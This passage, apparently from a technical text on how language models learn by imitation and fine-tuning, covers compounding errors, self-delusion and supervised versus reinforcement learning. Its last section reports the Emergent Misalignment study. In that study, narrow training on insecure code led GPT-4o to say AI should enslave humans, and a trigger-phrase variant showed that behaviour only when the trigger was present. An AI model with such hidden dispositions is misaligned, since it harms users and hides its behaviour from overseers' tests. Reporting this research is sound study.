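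Because only correct answers count, each model is scored on a different set of questions. The larger SmolLM2 base model solved 394 maths problems and the smaller one solved 40. The smaller instruction-tuned SmolLM model solved only 15. The weaker models probably solved mostly easy problems, so a difference in novelty could come from the model or from the problems. This weakens the finding that smaller SmolLM2 models are usually more novel than larger ones on these tasks. That pattern also did not appear when the SmolLM2 base models wrote without a context.

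Doubtful answers can also be counted as correct. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger SmolLM2 base model replied that it is not harmful, and scored 4.88. The instruction-tuned version warned that gum can block the digestive system, and scored 0.51. The reference answer is that the gum will pass through. Both replies counted as correct, perhaps because automatic scoring of TruthfulQA often relies on similarity to lists of true and false answers, and the warning shares the words "your digestive system" with a true one. The warning is the more novel of the two replies and also the more doubtful.

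Scores for single answers are noisy too. On a question about two cars, the same two models solved the problem in the same two steps and almost the same words, yet one solution scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. Davydov and colleagues intend the scores for comparing whole sets of outputs, and human judgment gives some support for that use. One person read 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers without knowing which model wrote which, and agreed with the measure about which answer was more novel 83% of the time.

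The main limit is that all these models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run the same search on most leading models because the developers don't publish the training data. Davydov and colleagues leave open whether much larger models memorise enough to cancel any gain in novelty from instruction tuning.

### Why a novel response may not be appropriate

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not show whether a response is appropriate. Like the MAUVE score, it does not depend on the context, so shuffling replies among conversations would not change it.

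A large corpus must contain "I'm so sorry for your loss" many thousands of times, yet it can be the right thing to write to a colleague whose father has died. A more original message might well be worse. The neighbour's offer of a bath and a lettuce would be just as new in a letter of condolence, but it would be appalling there.

Philosophers and psychologists who study creativity also distinguish novelty from value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that a meaningless string of letters can be new but worthless, and quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". The standard definition in psychology therefore requires a creative product to be both new and valuable, or appropriate to the task. Some philosophers reject the second condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly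 to torture them, and argue that it could be creative even though it fails at its purpose. If they are right, that is another reason not to assume that an original product suits its purpose.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history. Newton's calculus would have been new to him even if Leibniz had invented it first. Comparing a model's output with its training data tests for something like the first kind of novelty. If a model works out a reply that thousands of people have already sent privately, the reply is still new to the model, and the model hasn't copied it.

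Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested how novelty relates to appropriateness. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages of *New Yorker* fiction and passages that language models had written from summaries of those stories. The writers gave 8,618 ratings of whether an expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and seemed original. An expression counted as creative if it met all three conditions. Saakyan and colleagues then compared the ratings with a measure of n-gram novelty based on how improbable each expression was given the word sequences in the models' training data.

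In about 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter of expressions, readers did not judge the expression creative. Most of these expressions must still have fitted their context, since readers marked an expression as out of place in only 8% of all ratings. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty. For example, "Even when you're here, you're not here" has almost no unusual phrasing, but one writer admired it as a picture of an emotionally distant partner.

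In the human passages, n-gram novelty had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In the passages by OLMo and OLMo-2, two models with open training data, more novel expressions fitted less well. Each standard deviation of novelty lowered the odds of fitting by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. So although neither property implies the other, they can still be correlated, and in these models' writing novelty was a mild warning sign. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency in a small follow-up, but it was not statistically significant. (One of GPT-5's more novel efforts was "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which did not fit its context.)

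The false answers that TruthfulQA elicits are close to what many people have written, but a model can also give a wrong answer that nobody has written. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report in *TruthfulQA* that GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. They attribute the error to a failure to learn multiplication from the training text, and the model needn't have copied the number from anywhere.

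## What goes wrong when the imitator continues from its own words

A multiplication error matters more when the model has to keep using the result. Suppose GPT-3's 14,812 were the price of 1,241 chairs at £123 each, and the model went on to add delivery and work out a deposit. Every later figure would be wrong, even if the rest of the arithmetic was right. During training, the model predicts each token from text a person wrote, regardless of what the model would have written there. In use, it adds each token it generates to the context before predicting the next, so after a few paragraphs the context is mostly its own work. This difference between the contexts in training and those in use is called a distribution shift, and here the model's own responses cause it.

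### How mistakes add up

If a model writing walking directions to a station misspells a street name, it spoils one instruction. But if it writes "left" instead of "right" at the second junction, it may spoil all the later instructions too, because they describe streets the walker will never reach.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classical analysis of this problem. Let a task have $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which a cloned system chooses differently from the demonstrator, measured in the contexts that the demonstrator reaches. A wrong step costs at most 1. Until its first mistake, the system is in contexts like those in its training records, so $\epsilon$ describes it well. After that it may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, where $\epsilon$ implies nothing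 about its behaviour, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong. A first mistake at step 1 can therefore cost $T$, one at step 2 can cost $T-1$, and so on. If the error rate is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The general bound is $\epsilon T^2$, about twice as large, because the mistakes might all fall at the start, where they do the most damage.

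With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the general bound allows an average of 40 wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be $\epsilon T = 0.2$, or one wrong step in every five passages. The figure of 40 is a worst case, and most systems should do better, but the number of mistakes does grow with $T^2$ for some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before, and his formula gives about 18 mistakes at these values. The mistakes can also be spread very unevenly across passages. If the error rate were 0.001 at every step and no mistake could be corrected, about 82% of the passages would be perfect, and the others would on average be wrong for roughly half their length.

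For tasks where mistakes can be corrected, Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is then $uT\epsilon$. For a misspelt street name, $u$ is 1. For a wrong turn that takes five steps to undo, $u$ is about 5, so the average cost is at most 1. However, the $\epsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the contexts that the system itself reaches, and cloning does not control that rate. The system itself must have learned how to recover from its mistakes. Text contains some recoveries, such as "sorry, I meant right at the church", but people delete many of their mistakes before anyone else reads them, so a model probably sees fewer corrections than it needs.

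### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first clones the demonstrator in the usual way and lets the cloned system attempt the task. The demonstrator then states what he or she would have done in each situation the system reached, including those it reached by mistake. The developer adds these answers to the records, trains a new system on the whole collection and repeats the process. For the walking directions, a person would read a route that already contained the wrong turn and write the next instruction from there, perhaps "turn round at the post office". In this way the records come to include recoveries from the mistakes that this particular system makes. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the trained systems has a low error rate in its own contexts, provided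 that some system of its kind could fit all the collected answers well. The bound of $uT\epsilon$ then applies. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

DAgger needs a demonstrator throughout training, and the people who wrote the web aren't available for that. A stronger model can sometimes take their place. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small language models to carry out tasks on websites, first by having them imitate a larger model's successful attempts. When a small model then failed a task, the larger model found the first wrong step and rewrote everything from that point, including the small model's reasoning, plan and notes. Correcting only the clicks would have left the notes unchanged, and the small model reads them at every later step. In one shopping task, the small model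 had received an order code that it would need at the end, but it noted only that it was clicking the search box. The corrected note included the code.

On the TimeWarp benchmark, this method raised the success rate by about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over several alternatives, including cloning alone. Part of that gain may have come from other changes, since the larger model also wrote its corrections in the small model's style.

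### When length matters less

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenge the common view that the quadratic bound reflects an inherent limit of cloning. The classical analysis assumes a per-step error rate and bounds the damage it could do. Foster and colleagues instead ask how many demonstrations a system needs if it trains with the log loss, which language models use. The token losses in a passage add up to the loss for the whole passage, so a system that minimises their sum is fitting whole passages.

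Their argument is easiest to follow for a deterministic demonstrator, who always responds to the same context in the same way. Consider the probability that the system departs from the demonstrator at least once in a passage. Up to the first departure, the two have written the same words and are in the same context. It therefore makes no difference to this probability whether the demonstrator or the system is doing the writing, and one can estimate it from the demonstrator's passages without any distribution shift. A passage that contains a departure can lose at most $R$, the range of possible total scores. Combining this with a standard result about the log loss, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

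$$J(h) - J(\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the average total score, $h$ is the demonstrator's rule, $\pi$ is the system's, $|\Pi|$ is the number of rules the system could have learned, and $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations. The length $T$ does not appear.

For example, with 1,000 possible rules and 10,000 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the system falls short of the demonstrator by at most about 0.85% of $R$, whether the passages have 200 steps or 2,000. If each passage gets a single mark, length doesn't affect the maximum loss. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$, so the maximum loss grows in proportion to length rather than to its square.

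This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the system uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. A system with a separate rule for each step would have to choose among 1,000 rules 200 times, and the bound would exceed $R$ and guarantee nothing. The second is that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's own rule. If $\Pi$ contains only an approximation, the outcome depends on how one measures the approximation. When the best available rule disagrees with the demonstrator at some small rate per step, that rate can again be multiplied by the length.

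The guarantee is weaker for demonstrators whose responses vary, as people's do. The possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Length still has no effect if the whole passage receives a single mark. But if every step receives its own mark, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even one that consults the demonstrator during training. When no single choice has much effect on the final score, the number grows only in proportion to $T$.

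Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, extend these results to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Developers round such actions to a finite set of values, and the rounding errors can build up unless the environment tends to damp them and the system's behaviour changes smoothly. Language models don't have this problem because tokens already form a finite set.

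### What this guarantees about appropriateness

The learner in Foster and colleagues' analysis is not given the score, so the guarantee holds for any score we choose. We can choose one that gives 1 to a response in $A(x)$, the set that the people concerned would accept, and 0 to any other. With the same 1,000 rules and 10,000 demonstrations, their results imply that the system's rate of appropriate responses is within about 4.5 percentage points of people's, even when people's responses vary. If passers-by direct visitors correctly 95% of the time, the imitator will do so at least about 90.5% of the time. Nobody has to write down what makes directions correct or condolences tactful, which is a good reason to think that imitation can teach standards that no one has managed to state.

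The guarantee covers performance only up to the demonstrators' own level, so an imitator of careless guides may be just as careless. It also applies only to average performance over contexts from the same source as the demonstrations. Those contexts can include the tortoise message even if it doesn't appear in the records. But a kind of message that people rarely send hardly affects the average, so the system could get every one of those wrong.

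Foster and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial language task. A small neural network, of the same type as GPT-2, learned to complete strings of round, square and curly brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. A second network with the same design then learned from the first one's output, and each valid string scored one point. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator did worse as the strings got longer, which looks like the penalty the theory removes. They explain that longer strings require a more complicated rule, so there is more to learn. In support, they report that a measure of the demonstrator network's complexity, based on the size of its parameters, also rose with length.

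This explanation fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for how hard a rule is to learn. In two tasks where the rule stays the same at every length, making a simulated figure walk and playing an Atari game, the gap between imitator and demonstrator hardly grew between 50 and 500 steps, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. All these demonstrators were neural networks with the same design as their imitators. This guaranteed that each imitator could represent its demonstrator's rule, but there is no such guarantee when the demonstrators are human writers.

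Long generated texts often deteriorate, and some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suggested that this is a basic limit of next-token prediction. Foster and colleagues expect that it comes instead from imperfect learning, for instance from the network's design or the way its training proceeds. Their results make that plausible, though a bracket task cannot show that it holds for ordinary prose. DAgger can still be useful, as they show with a two-step problem in which the demonstrator's first choice is very hard to imitate but a bad first choice is easy to correct. DAgger solves this problem with a handful of attempts, while cloning needs far more data because it has to learn the first choice well.

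### Taking one's own choice as evidence

These results also assume that the learner can see whatever the demonstrator acts on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which it can't. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The learner's records show which box the expert opened each time and that the prize was always inside, but not that the expert knew this in advance.

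A learner can fit the records perfectly. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right to, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Now the learner has to choose for itself. It picks at random, as its probabilities suggest, and happens to pick box 1. If it treats this pick as it treated the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

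$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{picked 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The correct probability is still 1/2. The learner treats its own output as evidence about the world, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. It would be just as confident if it had picked the other box.

Their remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which in the theory of causation are changes imposed on a system from outside. Unlike the expert's pick, the learner's did not depend on where the prize was, so the calculation should leave out the probability of the pick given the prize's location, the 1 and the 0 in the formula above. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at 1/2. What the learner finds in the box still counts as evidence, so if it finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box.

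The bereaved caller shows how this could happen in conversation. Without the bank's greeting, a friend and a clerk were equally likely to have answered the phone, and the overall probability of asking for the death certificate was 0.31. If a model choosing at random makes that request and then treats its own words as evidence about who the caller phoned, the probability that she phoned the bank rises from 0.5 to $0.30/0.31$, or about 0.97. The model will then continue as a confident clerk would, although the caller has told it nothing new and may well have been hoping for a friend.

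The same inference would be fine in a short story, where the model's choice of words settles who answered the phone. Ortega and colleagues likewise point out that if the choice of box determined where the prize was, choosing box 1 would be a good reason to expect a prize there. The error arises only when a fact is already fixed outside the text. This may be why the problem is easy to overlook in a system trained to continue documents, since most of what a document describes doesn't have to match anything in the user's life.

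Self-delusion can also make a learner resistant to later evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A learner that treats its own choices as the expert's will count choosing machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 is the best. This multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is best by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. If machine 3 then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of $0.75/0.25 = 3$. They have still doubled overall, so the learner is more convinced that machine 3 is best even though it paid nothing.

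In one of three simulated runs, this learner chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times, and never tried the best machine. In another run it settled mostly on a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. In three further runs, the learner treated its choices as interventions. It tried more machines early on and chose the best one in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. These six short runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation of the odds does not depend on them.

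### Learning to intervene, and when there is no need

Unlike compounding error, self-delusion does not go away when the imitation is perfect. In the boxes example, the learner's probabilities already match the records exactly, so more records would not change them. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the learner chooses an action and continues from it, while an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, not on the action the learner took. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger deals with unfamiliar contexts and helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Here the expert's answers remain necessary however good the learner's predictions are.

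Recorded demonstrations alone cannot supply this training. If the learner opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of the record no longer applies. Another record in which the expert opened box 2 won't do either, because the prize was probably somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues described learning from such records as an open problem in 2021. It affects language models directly, since their training text consists of records by people who knew things that they did not write down. (If a model's deluded text later becomes training data, it will reinforce the delusion.)

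The problem disappears when the context reveals what the expert knew. Suppose a delivery company trains a model on its agents' conversations with customers. The agents could see each parcel's location on a screen, but the transcripts don't include the screen. When a customer asks where her parcel is, the model replies that it is in Leeds, because agents often give answers like that. It then tells her to expect the parcel tomorrow, which would follow if the parcel were in Leeds. If the developer puts the contents of the screen into the context, the model can name the right city, and its reply adds no information about where the parcel is. It then makes no difference whether the model treats that reply as evidence or as an intervention.

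Most contexts fall between these extremes. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts. A long, detailed message from a user therefore protects a model better than a short one. A chance to ask a question and get an answer also helps, if the model has learned to ask.

### Tests on language models

Recent experiments show that a language model's own mistakes can lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the proportion of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, in addition to the decline that comes with a longer context. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning and found that larger models were still susceptible to it.

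*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the self-conditioning experiments on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running sum, so they needed no plan and could fail only in carrying out the steps. Self-conditioning disappeared when the models used a thinking mode to write out their reasoning before answering, perhaps because fresh working gives a model something better to continue from than its earlier answers. In the paper's own experiments, models kept a written counter by adding 1 at each step, and this worked where the running sum had failed. So the damage depends on how demanding each step is, as well as on the number of steps. The paper also cites work by Laban and colleagues, which found that models that take a wrong turn in conversation do not recover.

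Self-conditioning has at least two possible explanations. Long lists of careless sums may be rare in human text, so the model is continuing from text unlike most of what it was trained on. Or the model may be inferring what kind of writer produced the list. Someone who got many of the last hundred sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong too, so a good imitator should predict another mistake. On this second explanation, the model responds badly because it imitates well. This would be related to self-delusion, with the writer's carelessness as the hidden fact. But the experiments were not designed to distinguish between the two explanations, and models with a thinking mode have had further training after imitation, which may have changed how they treat their own earlier answers.

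To test directly for self-delusion, an experimenter would train a model on demonstrators who knew a fact hidden from the model, as in the example of the boxes. They would then compare the model's confidence after a demonstrator's choice with its confidence after making the same choice itself. If Ortega and colleagues are right, a model trained only to imitate will be equally confident in both cases.

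## Fine-tuning on chosen examples and on feedback

A model could ask a bereaved caller whom she has phoned instead of guessing. If people seldom asked this in the transcripts the model learned from, a developer can write conversations in which someone does and train the model on them. The developer can also rate the model's own replies.

### Choosing whom to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation and uses the same loss $L$, though developers often compute it only on the response tokens. Because someone has chosen the responses, fine-tuning in effect gives most of the weight to one kind of speaker before the user types anything.

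In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how few examples this takes. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any reinforcement learning. Most of the responses came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They left out answers from Reddit's general question forum because the popular ones are often jokes. Jokes may suit that forum, but an assistant that imitated them would annoy people who wanted help. The researchers thus set a standard of appropriateness through their choice of examples, without having to state it.

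Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons and Google Bard's in 58%. The researchers also checked 50 responses and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Of the model's responses to 20 prompts unlike any training example, such as a request for stand-up comedy, 16 were acceptable. The model could also hold a coherent conversation, although none of the 1,000 training examples contained one. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

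In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. Crowd workers again approved, rating about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%, and nearly all the fine-tuned model's answers had an authoritative tone. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15% after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31%. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, one fine-tuned model gave a completely wrong answer, organized as an overview,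 a list of differences and a summary.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues judged LIMA mainly by raters' preferences, and Gudibande and colleagues' models also succeeded by that measure. Some of LIMA's success may therefore have come from raters mistaking style for substance, although Zhou and colleagues' own check of 50 responses makes it unlikely that all of it did. LIMA also started from a base model five times as large, which probably contained more knowledge.

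Gudibande and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to bring out what it already knows. A good base model needs only a few examples to show it what sort of response is wanted. A weaker one can learn to sound well informed, but a modest number of examples will not give it the knowledge it lacks. The examples may even do harm, because if ChatGPT knows an answer and the imitator doesn't, the imitator learns to answer confidently when it can only guess. This resembles the boxes problem, in which the expert also acted on something the learner could not see.

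Their own experiments test this explanation. They fine-tuned the same base model on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, and its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%. Those few examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test, so the model must already have learned many of the answers it now gave. Similarly, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school maths or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The task-specific models did far better on their tasks. So a thousand examples can change more than a model's tone, even if they work by drawing out an ability it already partly had.

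Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to work through problems. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions that included false starts and checks. The base version of Qwen3-14B went from 14.7% to 66.0% on a hard maths competition. When the researchers kept only the final write-up of each solution, the score was 17.0%. Training on long worked solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the competition score to 41.7% and the score on a graduate-level science test from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model must already have had the scientific knowledge and learned habits, such as backtracking, that helped it use that knowledge. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker base model, gained almost nothing in the maths competition from the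 same game. Ren and colleagues found that weak models tended to copy the length of the solutions but not the method.

The explanation therefore holds up fairly well if "what the model already has" includes both facts and parts of skills. The narrower claim that fine-tuning teaches only format does not fit these results.

### Marking the model's own replies

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains the tortoise message and the reply about the bath and the lettuce. Training makes that reply more probable, so all other replies together become less probable. But the loss does not distinguish an acceptable alternative, "Of course, I'll fetch him", from a useless one, "Yes, come round whenever you like". With enough examples, the useless reply would become rare because it never appears in the set, but no example directly labels it as bad.

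In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the reply receives a score $r(x,y)$. A fluent reply that does not fit the prompt can score low, even if people often say it elsewhere. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of replies to one prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight replies score 1 and the others 0, the good replies get about +1.73 and the bad ones about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the good replies more probable and those of the bad replies less probable. If all eight score 0, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

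Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

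If 60% of the old model's replies fit, and fitting replies score 1 while others score 0, then with $\beta$ = 0.5 about 92% of the new model's replies will fit. The fitting replies keep their relative proportions. A reply that had zero probability under the old model stays at zero, so this kind of training, too, mostly selects from what the model can already do.

If people misdirect one visitor in twenty, a perfect imitator does too. Training on scores changes the aim from matching people to scoring well, so the model can do better than the people it first imitated, provided that it sometimes gives right directions and the scores are correct.

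### Why scores help

For a maths problem, a program can check the answer. For a condolence message there is no such program, and as Sun and van der Schaar point out, qualities such as helpfulness are hard to write down as a formula. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers the first response of a pair is

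$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of people would choose it.

The benefit of a reward model is not obvious, because developers could train the language model on the pairs directly, making each preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. The replies that the language model writes during training add no information either, because the reward model, rather than a person, judges them. The researchers prove that the two methods produce the same model under idealised assumptions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scoring rules.

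Going through a reward model works better in practice. Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same human judgments, starting model, training algorithm and number of steps. For the indirect route, the language model generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the resulting model's summaries more often than those from the direct route.

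Swamy and colleagues then tested possible reasons. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, though more pairs should have helped further if they simply made the optimisation easier. The detour still helped when all the pairs came from a single model, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on reward models gaining more from varied data.

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated rule for writing, and training against the simple rule limits the search to models whose summaries score well under that rule. In support, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against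 its rivals, and these experiments cover only one task.

If they are right, feedback should be especially useful for making responses appropriate. Most people can see that "Yes, come round whenever you like" doesn't help the tortoise's owner, even if they would struggle to write a good reply themselves. Feedback should help less where judging an answer is as hard as giving one. For example, a rater who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one.

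### Comparing examples with feedback

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with each method on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt included the new values. A second task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from a model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning.

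With the new card values, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning on examples lowered it to 3.4%. For text descriptions of the streets, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with examples. The pattern was the same when the tasks used pictures. The model fine-tuned on examples failed to apply the new rule it had been given, as one would expect from a learner that repeats responses without regard to context.

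Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace this failure to the training examples. If the jack is worth 10 in every training prompt, a model that ignores the sentence about the jack has just as low a loss as one that reads it. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes on to targets. They gave models a prompt with new names for the moves but scored the answers by the old names. The models generally did almost as well as in training, so they could still solve the puzzles but were following the old instruction, which was no longer in the prompt.

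The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban example, they replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right" with four random words and stated in the prompt what each meant. Models trained this way followed unfamiliar instructions. Their success rate fell sharply on tests that secretly kept the old names, as it should for models that follow the prompt. Varied prompts did not teach them to solve harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes, but training on examples with worked reasoning helped a good deal. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two tasks. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that had itself learned the tasks by reinforcement learning, so the examples passed on some of the benefit of feedback.

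Reinforcement learning also trains a model on more attempts at each problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve other question sets, on subjects including science, planning and commonsense. The base model averaged 33.8 out of 100, and reinforcement learning raised this to 43.8. They then fine-tuned the base model on written solutions from different sources. One condition used a single correct solution per problem, and another used as many solutions as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000.

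| Source of the solutions | One per problem | As many as reinforcement learning used |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model, Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The model trained by reinforcement learning | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from that model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With enough solutions from the right source, the gap disappears. Hou and colleagues say that the best mixture generalises better than reinforcement learning, but its lead of 0.6 is about the size of the statistical error, and they trained each model only once. On a second base model the lead was 0.1, so it is safer to call the result a tie. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and including them helped, perhaps because many contained good steps. Training repeatedly on fewer solutions worked less well, even with the same amount of computation. Hou and colleagues think this is because the larger sets contain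 more rarely used methods.

Two closely related tests account for about 70% of the gap in the table's averages between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a single solution from Qwen3-14B. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning scored 45.7 and the fine-tuned model 1.1. Most MMLU-Pro questions offer ten options, so guessing should score about 10. A score of 1.1 suggests that the model was failing to give its answers in a form the scoring program could recognise. A good part of the gap in the averages may therefore come from answer formatting rather than poor reasoning.

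Short training can also make examples look worse than they are. Ren and colleagues found that after one pass through their maths examples, performance on other subjects had barely improved or had fallen, as earlier researchers had reported. After eight passes, it had recovered and in most cases exceeded the base model's. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples produced a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' preference for fresh solutions over repeated ones. The difference may be due to the data, since Ren and colleagues' long solutions came from a larger model and were probably harder to learn.

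Training on examples also teaches a model to use the context, if the context varies and using it lowers the loss. These experiments therefore do not support the claim that examples make a model memorise and feedback makes it generalise. Feedback has a practical advantage, because training with it produces many attempts in the model's own style and separates the better ones from the worse. In both comparisons where training on examples did as well as training on feedback, the best examples came largely from a model that had already been trained with feedback.

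### Narrow examples and broad changes

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior outside the trained task in ways the developer did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for help with code by supplying code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

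The model learned something broader than how to write flawed code, because its other behavior changed too. A control experiment suggests what it learned. The researchers kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. Someone who slips a flaw into a beginner's program probably wishes people harm, whereas someone who provides the same code for a class is being helpful. The result makes sense if training shifted the model's estimate of the kind of speaker it was supposed to be.

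The shift was incomplete, as most answers to the selected questions remained normal. In another version, the assistant in the training examples wrote flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and the trained model then gave misaligned answers mainly when that phrase was present. What this model learned can be called a disposition, but it may appear only in certain contexts, and a test that omits those contexts will miss it.

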